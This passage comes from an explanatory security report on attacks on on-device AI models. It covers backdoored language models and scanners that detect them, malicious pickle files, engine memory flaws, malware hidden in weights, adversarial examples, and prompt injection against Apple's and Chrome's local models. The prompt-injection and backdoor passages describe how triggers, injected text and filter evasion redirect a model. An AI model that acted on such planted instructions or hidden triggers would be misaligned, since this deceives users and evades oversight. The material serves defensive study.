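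Goldwasser and colleagues also built white-box undetectable backdoors, but only for certain simple networks that get some of their weights from random numbers. The attacker draws these numbers from a specially chosen distribution. Distinguishing them from ordinary random numbers would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended the white-box result to many more kinds of network, including language models, provided the developer obfuscates them first. They assume a very strong form of obfuscation, which makes any two programs indistinguishable if they are similar in size and compute the same answers. An attacker can then hide a signature checker inside the obfuscated network, where someone reading the file cannot recognise it. Known methods for such obfuscation are far too slow for a phone app, and the tools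 developers use, such as ModelObfuscator, offer no comparable guarantee. Neither result shows that a backdoor in an ordinary, readable model file is undetectable.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. The signature in Ngo and colleagues' attack depends on the picture's exact bits, so the host program could change the lowest bit of every colour value before running the model. This would invalidate the signature but barely change the filter's ordinary answers. JPEG compression could have the same effect. An attacker who expected this would have to store the signature in a feature of the picture that survives such changes.

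In 2024 Goldwasser and another group of colleagues gave a more general method and proved that it works even against undetectable backdoors, provided the correct answers follow a known mathematical pattern. Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and the attacker has chosen 5 as a trigger. To get the answer for 5, the user picks a random number, say 7, and asks the model about 7 and about 12, which is 5 + 7. The model answers 21 and 36, and the user subtracts to get 15, the correct answer for 5, without ever giving the model the trigger.

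The method doesn't require access to the weights, but it does require that the correct answers follow a rule such as a linear function or a polynomial. No such rule connects pixels to nudity, for example, so the proofs don't apply to an image filter, and they don't apply to a language model either.

Practical methods for language models instead retrain the model or remove parts of it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. Targeted latent adversarial training did better in the models researchers tested. It disturbs the model's activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway, so the defender doesn't have to know the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes another approach that relies on internal mechanisms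 shared by different backdoors.

All of these change the weights. A developer can use them before releasing an app, but a user who retrained the model inside someone else's app would usually have to repackage the app and break its signature.

### Detectors for language models

Microsoft developed a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training text, including examples that an attacker used to plant a backdoor. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text and looks for fragments that keep recurring. It then tests each fragment as a possible trigger by measuring how it changes the model's output and attention, the part of the computation that determines which earlier words affect the next one. Using the scanner requires running the model, but not retraining it or knowing in advance what the backdoor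 does.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. All 41 backdoors made the model produce a fixed output. The review warns that the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model not to react to inputs that nearly match the trigger.

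Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. This matters because most models are presumably clean. If 10 of 1,000 models had backdoors and the scanner wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones, it would find about 9 of the 10 and raise about 50 false alarms.

Another kind of detector, the linear probe, is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to recognise when the model is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, a probe gave a higher score to a triggered case than to a normal one more than 99% of the time, even when its training examples did not contain the trigger. The review cautions that a probe may fail on a different family of models, or on a backdoor trained to evade it. A probe also needs access to the activations while the model runs,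 so someone would have to build it into the inference engine or the host program.

A third method can find themes related to a trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with a marker for deployment. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the behaviour. In another model, surrounding a prompt with two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* switches off the safety training, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. An investigator could follow up either clue, but neither would prove that the model has a backdoor.

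Microsoft's test used backdoors with fixed outputs, but many other kinds are possible. *Lethe* (2025) divides backdoors into those with a single fixed trigger, those that need several triggers together, and those that respond to a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure. The last group has no recurring fragment for a scanner to find. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), which tries to make models recognise their own backdoors, used five types in its tests. One unlocks harmful answers with a code word, and another makes a coding model write insecure programs when the prompt gives a certain year. A third, SHIP, frees a model from an instruction to discuss only one subject.

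## Model files that carry or trigger malicious code

A model file can be used to attack a computer even if the model has no backdoor. Reports of "malware in AI models" often confuse three ways this can happen. Some file formats can contain instructions that run code when a program loads the file. Other formats hold only data, but a malformed file can exploit a bug in the inference engine that reads it. An attacker can also store malware among the weights, where it does nothing until other code extracts and runs it.

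### Formats that run code on loading

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects, and the PyTorch framework adopted it for model files. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object. To restore a table of weights, for example, the instructions might name a PyTorch function that builds such tables, supply the shape and the numbers, and call the function.

Whoever makes a pickle file chooses which functions it calls. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the file's instructions can import and call almost any Python function, including one that passes a command to the operating system. An attacker can therefore add such a call to a working model, and the command will run while the program is loading the file, before anyone has given the model an input. Security researchers have warned about this since 2011, but pickle has remained popular because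 it can save almost any object with no extra work.

Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, released the safetensors format in September 2022. A safetensors file holds the weights with their names and shapes and cannot call a function, so the loading program has to get the model's structure from elsewhere. GGUF, llama.cpp's format, also restricts a file to predefined kinds of data. Neither format prevents a backdoor in the weights.

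In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories, but counted only those created between July 2025 and June 2026. The difference probably means that new models use pickle much less, while older ones stay in circulation. Many repositories also keep a pickle copy of a model beside the safetensors one.

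Phone apps usually load LiteRT or Core ML files, so pickle files mainly endanger developers, who download published models to retrain or convert them. An attacker who took over a developer's computer this way could alter the app before the developer signed it, which would then harm users. Desktop programs written in Python may load pickle files directly.

### Why safe loading modes have failed

PyTorch now loads pickle files in a "weights-only" mode by default, which permits only functions on a short list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained a model that this mode would block. Some libraries switch the mode off for that reason, including flair, a language-processing library. One of flair's models has been downloaded more than a million times, and people who load it through flair lose PyTorch's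 protection, perhaps without knowing it.

The list can also fail to stop an attack. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports a method that gets malicious code past the weights-only mode.

Keras, another framework, also has a "safe mode". A Google vulnerability record, republished by Luxembourg's incident response centre CIRCL, states that a crafted file could run arbitrary code even in this mode, in versions from 3.0.0 until 3.11.0 fixed the flaw. Researchers found less serious flaws in later versions. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-1669* (2026) describes a model file that could make Keras read other files on the computer, which might disclose private data without running any code. GCVE's *CVE-2026-0897* (2026) describes a model file that declared a table of weights so large that Keras ran out of memory and crashed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of either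 flaw when it assessed them.

Both frameworks try to filter formats that can contain far more than a table of numbers. A strict filter blocks harmless models, which leads people to turn it off, while a looser one gives an attacker more functions to use. PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list of permitted functions for each library by analysing which ones the library's own models need. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and stopped all 84 malicious ones, but an attacker might still combine permitted functions to do harm.

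### Malicious models on public repositories

According to Kellas and colleagues, researchers have found models on Hugging Face that steal passwords and other credentials, collect information about the computer, or open a connection through which an attacker can control it. Almost all of these models use pickle. ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel format also permit operations that attackers could abuse, but Kellas and colleagues know of no real attack that uses either format.

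Counts of malicious models vary widely. Pradhan and colleagues cite one search that found 91 among about 760,000 models, or about 1 in 8,400, and another that found 14 among 12,793, or about 1 in 900. The searches used different detectors and different samples, so the difference does not show a trend. Not every such file is the work of a criminal, as Pradhan and colleagues' examples include a test model named "dont_download_this".

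Loading untrusted files is also an old problem in ordinary software. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories for language-model software. Unsafe loading of stored objects appeared 22 times, as did command injection, and code injection appeared 24 times. The study found no type of programming weakness unique to language models.

### Flaws in the engine

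A GGUF or LiteRT file cannot name a function for the program to call, but the engine code that reads the file can have bugs. Most engines are written largely in C or C++, which do not automatically stop a program from writing outside the memory it has reserved.

Suppose a file declares a table with 65,537 rows of 65,536 one-byte weights. The table needs 4,295,032,832 bytes, but a 32-bit counter restarts from zero after 4,294,967,295, so it ends up at 65,536. The engine reserves only that many bytes, copies in however much data the file supplies, and overwrites whatever comes next in memory. The program usually crashes, but an attacker who chooses the extra data carefully may be able to make the program run it as code.

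llama.cpp has had several flaws of this kind. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes one in the code that reads GGUF files and rates it 8.9 out of 10 for severity. The developers' fix missed some places. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, states that a file could still write at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of the reserved memory. The developers have since fixed that as well. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) records a further overflow in the code that reads tables of weights.

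In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, the security company Cyera reports ten flaws that it found in llama.cpp. Five still had no official patch on 1 June 2026, including two that Cyera rates 9.2 for severity, so the company published its own patches. The two flaws rated 9.2 are in llama.cpp's server, which a program does not need to run if it embeds only the library.

ONNX Runtime's developers fixed similar problems in early 2026. Their release notes, copied in NewReleases' *pypi onnxruntime 1.24.1*, mention a flaw that let a model load arbitrary files as if they were its own external data. NewReleases' *pypi onnxruntime 1.24.3* lists several reads and writes outside reserved memory. A malicious LoRA adapter, a small file that modifies a model, could cause one of them. Adapters, which Chrome downloads separately, therefore need as much care as the main model.

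The files used to prepare a language model's input can also trigger memory errors. NVD's *CVE-2026-1260* (2026) describes an invalid memory access in SentencePiece, Google's library for splitting text into the pieces that a model processes. A crafted file for the library can cause it.

OSV's *CVE-2022-23561* (2022), a clear official example for LiteRT itself, describes a model file that could make the engine write outside an array. Other engines for phones and small devices have had more recent flaws. Arm NN, which can also read LiteRT files, could crash on a crafted one, though OffSeq's *CVE-2026-42627* lists no known attacks. ExecuTorch, PyTorch's engine for devices, had a loading flaw that Averlon's *CVE-2025-54950* rates 9.8 because it might let an attacker run code. Such ratings estimate how much damage a flaw could do and are not evidence that anyone has exploited it.

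### The host's privileges and its copy of the engine

The engine normally runs inside the host program, so an attacker who takes over the engine can do whatever the host can. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA TensorRT ONNX File Parsing Heap-based Buffer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (August 2026) described a flaw in NVIDIA's engine that lets an attacker run code "in the context of the current process".

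If that process is a messaging app, the code can read messages, can probably use the network, and can use the camera if the user has given the app access to it. In a photo editor without network access, the code could read pictures but would have no direct way to send them anywhere. On a computer, code in an ordinary program can usually read all of the user's documents, and code in a service with administrator rights could take control of the whole machine.

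The attacker also has to get the file to the engine. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people download models of their choice, so a malicious file can arrive the same way as any other. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026), an unconfirmed mailing-list report of further llama.cpp flaws, notes that both programs use GGUF. An app that loads only its developer's model is harder to attack, because the attacker must first replace that model.

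Another program on the user's computer may be able to replace the model file. But that program can already read most of what the host application can, so the attacker gains little unless the host has access that the program lacks, such as permission to use the microphone.

Many apps contain their own copy of the engine, so a fix to llama.cpp reaches users only after each developer notices it, rebuilds the app with the new engine and releases it, and the user installs the update. The app's version number doesn't show which version of the engine it contains. A developer who adopted only the July 2025 fix would have kept shipping the vulnerable code that fix missed. Apps that use an engine supplied by the operating system avoid this delay because one system update fixes the engine for all of them.

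### Malware stored in the weights

A 32-bit weight has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent, which sets its approximate size, and 23 for its exact value. Most weights therefore have the form

*w* = ±(1 + *m* / 2²³) × 2ⁿ

where *m* is a whole number from 0 to 2²³ − 1. Replacing the lowest 8 bits changes *m* by at most 255, so the weight changes by at most 255 / 2²³, or about 0.003%. A weight of 0.137 would move by less than 0.000004. Each weight can then hold one byte of unrelated data, and a model with a billion weights, which fills 4 gigabytes, could hold 1 gigabyte.

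Wang, Liu and Cui (2021), in *EvilModel*, replaced three of the four bytes in every weight of selected neurons (units that each combine many inputs) with hidden data, rather than only the lowest bits. They tested this on a 178-megabyte version of the AlexNet network that classified pictures of clothing. Each neuron in the layer best suited to the method had 4,096 weights and so could hold 12 kilobytes. With 2,285 neurons replaced, the model held 26.8 megabytes of hidden data and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. Retraining the rest of the network raised the capacity to 36.9 megabytes with the same loss of accuracy.

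This worked because AlexNet is far larger than the clothing task requires, and many of its neurons hardly matter. Models for phones have less spare capacity. When the researchers used the same method to hide 3.4 megabytes in MobileNet, a 13.55-megabyte phone model, without retraining it, its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 39.7%.

In *MalModel*, Hua, Bai and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to phones. Their tool picks the layers least affected by the changes and replaces only as many bytes per weight as the malware requires. They measured accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet pictures.

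| Model | File size | Hidden malware | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 4.73 MB | 2.09 MB | 55.2% | 54.85% |
| SqueezeNet | 4.73 MB | 3.16 MB | 55.2% | 0.95% |
| MobileNetV2 | 13.9 MB | 6.03 MB | 65.3% | 65.15% |
| MobileNetV2 | 13.9 MB | 9.63 MB | 65.3% | 0.1% |

The sudden collapse follows from the number format. SqueezeNet has 1.24 million weights, so two bytes from each provide about 2.5 megabytes. Anything larger needs a third byte from each weight. Replacing two bytes changes a weight by less than 0.8%, but replacing three also overwrites the lowest bit of the exponent, which can make the weight nearly four times as large or as small. MobileNetV2 reaches the same limit at about 7 megabytes.

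Quantized weights leave much less room for hidden data because they have few unimportant bits. Replacing the lowest 8 bits of an 8-bit weight would replace the whole weight. Using only the last bit of each weight would provide 125 megabytes in a model with a billion weights, but each altered weight would move by a full step. With a scale of 0.02, a stored 7 would become a 6, and the weight would fall from 0.14 to 0.12, a change of 14%. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) likewise attributes the large capacity of the models it tested to the number of bits they use for each weight. The rounding in quantization also destroys most of any data already hidden in a model's low bits.

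Malware hidden in a model's weights does not run when the inference engine uses those weights in its calculations. EvilModel needs a separate program on the device to read the altered weights in the right order, reassemble the malware and start it. MalModel adds this extraction code to the app's inference engine and uses a trigger detector, adapted from DeepPayload, to decide when to run the malware. Hua and colleagues completed the whole attack in 24 of 58 Google Play apps. The attack measurably slowed the app. SqueezeNet took 726 milliseconds to start with 2.09 megabytes of malware inside, compared with 44 milliseconds without it.

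An attacker who can already run an extraction program on the device could have that program download the malware, so hiding the malware in a model provides no new access. It does help the attacker get past scanners, and may let them deliver new malware through an app's ordinary model updates. EvilModel and MalModel are researchers' demonstrations, and the criminals who upload pickle files have had little need for such complex methods.

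A defender can disable malware hidden in a model's weights without finding it. Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, do this by reordering the weights. If a layer adds 2*a* + 3*b*, swapping the two neurons along with their weights gives 3*b* + 2*a*. The total is the same, but the malware's bytes are now in the wrong order. Earlier versions of this defence left many of a language model's weights in place, while Wood and Stringer can move all of them. Reordering changes the model's answers slightly because of rounding.

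Wood and Stringer also show that an attacker can store data in the order of a layer's neurons, without changing any weight's value. A layer of 4,096 neurons can hold only about 43,000 bits this way, or 5.4 kilobytes, because its neurons have 4,096! possible orders (4,096 × 4,095 × ... × 1). But the method doesn't use spare bits in the weights, so in principle quantization would not reduce the capacity much.

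### What scanners look for and miss

Antivirus programs mostly look for fragments of known malware or suspicious behaviour, and scattering malware among a model's weights breaks up those fragments. When Wang and colleagues submitted models with hidden malware to VirusTotal, none of its 58 antivirus engines raised an alert, and VirusTotal identified the models as ordinary ZIP archives. Hua and colleagues submitted seven apps with hidden malware, and none of 62 engines flagged any of them, although at least 22 engines had recognised each piece of malware in its original form.

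Despite those results, antivirus companies could learn to recognise MalModel's extraction code, which is still in the app. The hidden data is harder to find. A tool for detecting hidden messages in pictures gave models the same score with and without malware. Comparing the model's hash with that of the publisher's own copy would still reveal the change, if that copy was clean.

Scanners made for models mainly check pickle files. They read a file's instructions without running them and compare the functions it names with a list. Qin and colleagues tested three such scanners on 685 harmless files for which Hugging Face had no scan result.

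| Scanner | What it flags | Files it could scan | Scanned files it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Functions on a list of dangerous ones | 69.5% | 0% |
| PickleScan | A combination of both approaches | 98.4% | 22.8% |
| Fickling | Functions missing from a list of safe ones | 99.6% | 99.4% |

Fickling warns about nearly every one of these files, so its warnings are almost useless here. ModelScan raised no false alarms but could not read almost a third of the files, and it missed every example of a new attack that Qin and colleagues devised. None of the three scanners could examine malicious files packaged so that only the framework finds the pickle data. The most successful attack in Pradhan and colleagues' tests evaded scanners 63% of the time.

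Hugging Face, which uses PickleScan among other tools, had labelled 8,859 of the pickle files in Qin and colleagues' sample. It called 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues treat all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless, including one with 600,000 downloads a month. The "caution" label is so common, appearing on a third of the labelled files, that users have good reason to ignore it.

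DITTO, Qin and colleagues' own scanner, follows the steps a pickle file would take and judges each function by how the file uses it. It caught all 92 malicious models in a collection the team assembled, and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. Even that rate would be a burden on a large repository. If 12 in every 100,000 models were malicious, as in the larger of the two searches, DITTO would flag those 12 along with about 700 harmless ones.

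Some commercial scanners also examine formats used on phones. Palo Alto Networks' *shethjenil / Google-OCR* shows that the scanner marked one LiteRT model "suspicious" in May 2026 because it contained unknown operators. These may just be custom operations written by the developer. The model file names a custom operation, but the host program must supply its code, so an inspector would need to look in the host to find out what the operation does.

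## Crafted inputs and untrusted callers

An attacker can mislead a host program without altering its model, engine or code. For example, a messaging app might blur any picture that its model scores above 0.5 for explicit content. If a sender crafts an explicit picture to score 0.3, the app shows it unblurred. The engine computes the score correctly and the app follows its rule, but the rule assumes that the score reflects what is in the picture.

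A browser or operating system that lets other software use its model has to decide which websites, extensions and apps can call it, and those callers may pass text from strangers to the model.

### From gradients to adversarial examples

During training, a computer works out how each weight contributes to the model's error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker with white-box access can use almost the same calculation, keeping the weights fixed, to work out how each pixel value contributes to the error and then adjust the pixels to increase it. The list of these contributions, one for each pixel value, is the gradient.

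A standard method called projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in many small steps. In one common version, each step is

*x*ₖ₊₁ = P(*x*ₖ + *α* · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₖ, *y*)))

where *x*ₖ is the picture after *k* steps, *y* is the correct answer, *L* is a penalty that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ∇*L* is the gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, up or down, and *α* sets the size of the step. P, the projection, pulls back any pixel value that has moved more than a fixed limit *ε* from the original. In words, the attacker finds the direction that makes the model more wrong for each pixel value, moves every value slightly that way, undoes whatever exceeds the limit, and repeats. To force a particular wrong answer, the attacker instead reduces the penalty for that answer.

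Very small changes to a picture can be enough because their effects add up across its many values. Suppose the filter's total for an explicit picture is 1.2 before the sigmoid, which gives a score of 0.77. The picture has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that moving any one of them by 0.01 changes the total by 0.00001. If the attacker moves every value by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by 1.505 to −0.305, and the score drops to 0.42. No value has moved by more than 3 of its 255 brightness levels. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.004.

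### What white-box access adds

LiteRT runs models but does not normally compute gradients, which gives some protection to developers who ship their models unencrypted. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) removed most of that protection with REOM, the conversion tool later used on SafetyCore. They searched 173,905 Google Play apps and extracted 244 LiteRT models. Existing tools could turn only 16 of these into PyTorch models with usable gradients, because the others contained quantization steps, mobile-only operations or connections that the tools mishandled. REOM, which removes or replaces these parts, converted 226 of the 244 (92.6%). The 18 failures all involved custom or outdated operations for which it found no equivalent.

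Zhou and colleagues then attacked nine image models for which they had suitable test pictures. For comparison, they also used a similar public model, retrained for the same task, to prepare attacks, as an attacker without usable gradients might. The table gives the PGD results for four of the nine. An attack succeeds if the model misclassifies a picture it had previously classified correctly. The limits apply to the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes) rather than to each pixel value.

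| Model's task | REOM, limit 0.01 | REOM, limit 0.1 | REOM, limit 1.0 | Similar public model, limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 89.0% | 96.1% | 99.7% | 10.2% |
| Plants | 72.3% | 80.4% | 99.9% | 41.4% |
| Skin cancer | 1.9% | 20.6% | 100% | 3.0% |
| Sign language | 0.6% | 31.1% | 100% | 12.4% |

The paper's headline comparison, 89% with REOM and 10% without, therefore comes from one model, and the REOM attack could change the input only a hundredth as much as the attack without it. Other models were much harder to fool with changes that small. At the largest limit on changes, REOM attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time on all nine models, but attacks prepared on similar models succeeded at most 42% of the time. Forcing a chosen wrong answer was harder, with success rates of 72% to nearly 100% at that limit.

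### Attacks on working apps

Many developers build their models by retraining public ones, and an attacker can use this to target an app's model without converting it. Huang and Chen (2022) did so in *Smart App Attack*, before REOM was available. They extracted an app's model and compared its layers with those of public models to identify which model the developer had started from and which layers the developer had retrained. They then retrained the public model in the same way to distinguish just two classes, the one they wanted to attack and the one the app most often confused with it. This gave them a model closely related to the app's, with gradients they could use to prepare altered pictures.

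Huang and Chen found 394 apps with LiteRT models among 63,112 from Google Play. They set aside 280 that used only Google's standard models for detecting faces, barcodes and text. Of the remaining 114 apps, 53 had models retrained from public ones, and the attack fooled 38 of these (71.7%). The 15 failures do not show that the other models were robust, because in some cases the app had no readable list of labels from which the researchers could choose a class to attack, and in others they lacked enough pictures of a rare subject, such as prostate cancer.

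They report how many of 50 altered pictures fooled each of three apps. A skin cancer app misclassified 47 pictures of melanoma, and in the example shown it told the user that the skin was healthy. A driving app misread 38 stop signs, and an app that reads out the value of banknotes misidentified 28 pictures of a 500-rupee note. Fooling an app at least once is much easier. In an earlier experiment, *Robustness of on-device Models* (Huang, Hu and Chen, 2021) counted all ten target apps as successfully attacked, although only 23% of the altered pictures produced a wrong answer.

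The researchers altered pictures, not physical signs or banknotes, so their results do not show that a marked banknote would fool a phone's camera. An attacker also needs a way to get the altered picture into the app, which is easier with a messaging app than with one that photographs the user's own skin.

### One exposed copy, many devices

Two phones with the same model file will give practically the same answer to the same picture. An attacker can therefore extract the model from their own phone, test altered pictures on it as often as they like, and send the victim only those that fool it. Even if the victim's phone is fully secure against intruders, its copy of the model has the same weaknesses, unless the victim's app prepares pictures differently or has received a new version of the model.

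The exposure often extends beyond one app. Of the 267 LiteRT models that Huang, Hu and Chen extracted in 2021, 213 (79.8%) had the same weights as at least one other. Of those, 182 were Google's standard models, but identical pairs also appeared in unrelated apps. Apps with different models can be vulnerable too if the models were retrained from the same public model. Retraining often leaves the early layers unchanged, so an input altered to mislead those layers in one model is likely to mislead them in the other. In the 2021 tests, attacks that used knowledge of the public model worked more than three times as often as attacks without it.

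Sharing a model across devices also weakens the usual defences. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against an attacker who takes a model from one device and uses it to attack others. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist altered inputs, stopped none of these attacks, because the attacker had the hardened model and could look for inputs that still fooled it. Adding random behaviour to the model stopped at most 5% of attacks, and under 1% when the attacker could try each picture ten times.

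Their own defence, VeilNN, gives each user a slightly different model by adding parts whose effects cancel out, splitting and merging layers, and changing the weights. These changes reduce accuracy by about 3% on average. An attacker with one of the altered models fooled the others 45.5% of the time, compared with 80.0% for an attacker with the developer's original model. VeilNN may therefore be of little help to a developer whose earlier releases contain the original.

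Zhang and colleagues tested standard laboratory networks, not apps. Per-user models would also make outside checks harder, because no two users' hashes would match and testing one copy would cover only one of many variants.

### Prompt injection

Attacks on language models can be simpler. Markers separate a language model's instructions from the material it works on, but the model has only learned from examples to respect them. Nothing enforces the separation the way an operating system stops one app from reading another's memory. A sentence in an email can therefore act as an instruction to the model that summarises the email.

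In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places text where the victim's app will read it, such as in a web page, a message or a PDF, without ever using the app themselves. For example, if a mail app summarises new messages, an attacker could send an email containing text that makes the model report that the user's bank wants them to log in at a certain address. The report appears in the app's own window, where the user may trust it more than the original email.

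The damage depends on what the host app does with the model's output. If the app only displays a summary, the attacker can deceive the user but cannot act on their behalf. If the app lets the model choose which messages to delete or forward, the attacker may be able to influence that choice. A developer can reduce the risk by restricting the form of the answer. Google's *The Prompt API* (2025), the guide to Chrome's main interface for its local language model, shows how to make the model answer only "true" or "false" to a question about a post. If a website used this to detect abusive comments, a commenter might still get the wrong verdict but could not make the model write a phishing message.

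### RSAC's test of Apple's model

RSAC, the company that runs the RSA security conference, tested whether prompt injection works on the language model built into Apple's operating systems. Apps can reach this model only through Apple's programming interface. In *Rotten Apples*, RSAC infers from the model's behaviour that Apple filters the model's input and output, and that a request fails if either filter finds unsafe content. As far as the researchers could tell, neither users nor apps can read the model's weights directly.

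Each test combined an ordinary task, such as changing a text to American spelling, with a text that the attacker only partly controlled. The researchers tried to make the model abandon the task and return offensive or harmful wording they had chosen, which meant getting past both filters and the model's own training. They succeeded 76% of the time across 100 randomly assembled prompts, even though they had no access to the model's weights.

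RSAC reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025. According to RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, Apple has since hardened its systems against the attack, and the protections arrived with iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026. RSAC advises people with earlier versions to update. It does not give a success rate for the attack on the new versions, and other techniques may still work.

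The researchers called the model through the operating system with prompts they had assembled themselves, and they do not report attacking any app from the App Store. They inferred that an attacker "might be able to access" health data from a fitness app or family videos from an editing app. *Rotten Apples* says that the harm depends on the data and functions available to the model and on any defences the developer has added. An app that never passes outside text to the model is not exposed to this attack.

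RSAC also estimated that between 100,000 and more than 1 million people were using apps that could expose them to the attack. It based this on the number of App Store reviews, assuming that 0.5% to 5% of customers write one. That assumption alone produces a tenfold range. The estimate includes people with apps that use the model, whether or not anyone could have injected text into those apps. RSAC saw no sign that anyone had used the attack against real users.

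### Who may call Chrome's model

Chrome lets other people's code use its local model, Gemini Nano. Extensions have had general access since Chrome 138, in June 2025, and websites since Chrome 148, in May 2026. A caller can send text, pictures or sound to the model and receive text. Google's suggested uses include answering questions about a page, hiding articles on topics the user dislikes, and creating calendar entries from a web page.

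MDN's *Prompt API*, part of a widely used reference for web developers, states that a website can start the model only if the page uses an encrypted HTTPS connection and the user has recently interacted with it. Any click is enough, even one unrelated to AI. Google requires this interaction only to start the model, not for each later request. Its guide mentions no permission prompt like the one for the camera or microphone.

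By default, the main page and frames from the same site can use the model. A frame from another site, such as an embedded advertisement, can use it only if the main page grants access. According to MDN's *Permissions-Policy*, a site can also send a list of permitted origins, which overrides permission given to an individual frame. These rules do not cover scripts that a site loads directly into its own page from an advertising or analytics company. Browsers treat such scripts as part of the page, so the scripts can call the model whenever the page can.

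A web page has to supply the model's input, so the model can only process what the page already has. Using the model does not in itself give a website access to the user's files, other tabs or other websites. A hostile site could still use the visitor's processor and battery for its own purposes. It might also learn something about the computer from whether the model is available, because Chrome requires either more than 4 gigabytes of graphics memory or at least 16 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

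An extension can do more than an ordinary website, because users often allow extensions to read the pages they visit. It can pass a page's contents to the model and act on the answer. Chromium's *Prompt API for extension*, an early developer note, says extensions can also call the model from worker scripts, which run in the background. Google's guide rules this out for ordinary websites.

Prompt injection then becomes a risk even if the extension isn't malicious. With the extension that turns web pages into calendar entries, a page could include text that makes the model produce a false appointment with a link to a fraudulent site. The extension would add this appointment to the user's calendar, which the page can't access directly. The attack would be less likely to succeed if the extension showed the user each entry before saving it.

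### The dispute over Chrome's design

Google's main argument for a shared model is efficiency. In *Intent to Ship*, the proposal to open the interface to websites, Bogadi (2026) points out that websites would otherwise supply their own models, which takes more of the user's bandwidth and disk space. Bogadi also argues that a built-in model is easier for developers to use. Organisations that object can block the model altogether, or they can use a separate policy that stops websites and extensions from using the built-in AI interfaces but leaves Chrome's other local AI features on.

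There is also a reasonable case for omitting a permission prompt, since a page gains no new data by calling the model and people who see too many prompts tend to accept them without reading. But a prompt would tell users that the page is running an AI model on their computer, which an unrelated click does not.

Mozilla opposes the interface. In the discussion after Bogadi's proposal, Alex Russell, who works on Microsoft Edge, objected that websites could break when a browser replaced its model, because the interface gives developers no way to request a particular version. Edge had planned to offer the interface with a different model, but Russell said his team would switch it off for now. Reilly Grant, from the Chrome team, replied that the browser should choose the model. He feared that developers who could see the version would write code for particular models instead of checking which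 features were available.

The engineers who approve such changes to Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, met twice to discuss the objections. In late May they agreed there was "significant cause for concern" about whether websites would work across different browsers' models. They asked the team to consider a public set of tests and a fully open-source implementation, but did not ask it to withdraw the interface, which had already reached users.

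This argument was about compatibility, but it also applies to security. A developer might test a comment filter against hundreds of attempted injections and find that it resists nearly all of them. Those results may not hold after Chrome replaces the model, and the website cannot directly detect that change. Attackers are better placed because they can install Chrome, get the current model and test their text before publishing it, just as they can with an image model from a phone app.

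### Browser assistants that use cloud models

Assistants in browser side panels are different. They often rely on large models in the cloud, and the browser may let them read the current page or take actions for the user.

In two attacks, CVE-2026-0628 and BragJack, extensions hijacked browser assistants backed by cloud models. The first exploited a flaw in Chrome that let a malicious extension insert code into a privileged page. An extension normally has only the permissions the user has granted it, but if it can take control of a panel to which the browser has given wider permissions, it can use those too, even if nobody has tampered with the model or injected a prompt.

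Moving the assistant's model onto the user's computer would not have prevented such a hijack, because the attacker gains the panel's permissions, not the model's weights. If the browser allowed a local model only to return text, a hijacker would gain little beyond free text generation. To limit the damage, a browser maker has to restrict what the panel can do and keep extensions out of it, wherever the model runs.

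## Malicious programs that use a model

In 2018 IBM Research built DeepLocker, demonstration malware that used an embedded model to recognise its victim. It worked as ordinary video-conferencing software, but it also contained a neural network trained to recognise one person's face and an encrypted copy of the WannaCry ransomware (malware that encrypts the victim's files and demands payment). The software passed camera images to the network. When the network recognised the chosen person, the program decrypted the ransomware and ran it. Other people could use the software without triggering the ransomware.

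### How DeepLocker hides its target

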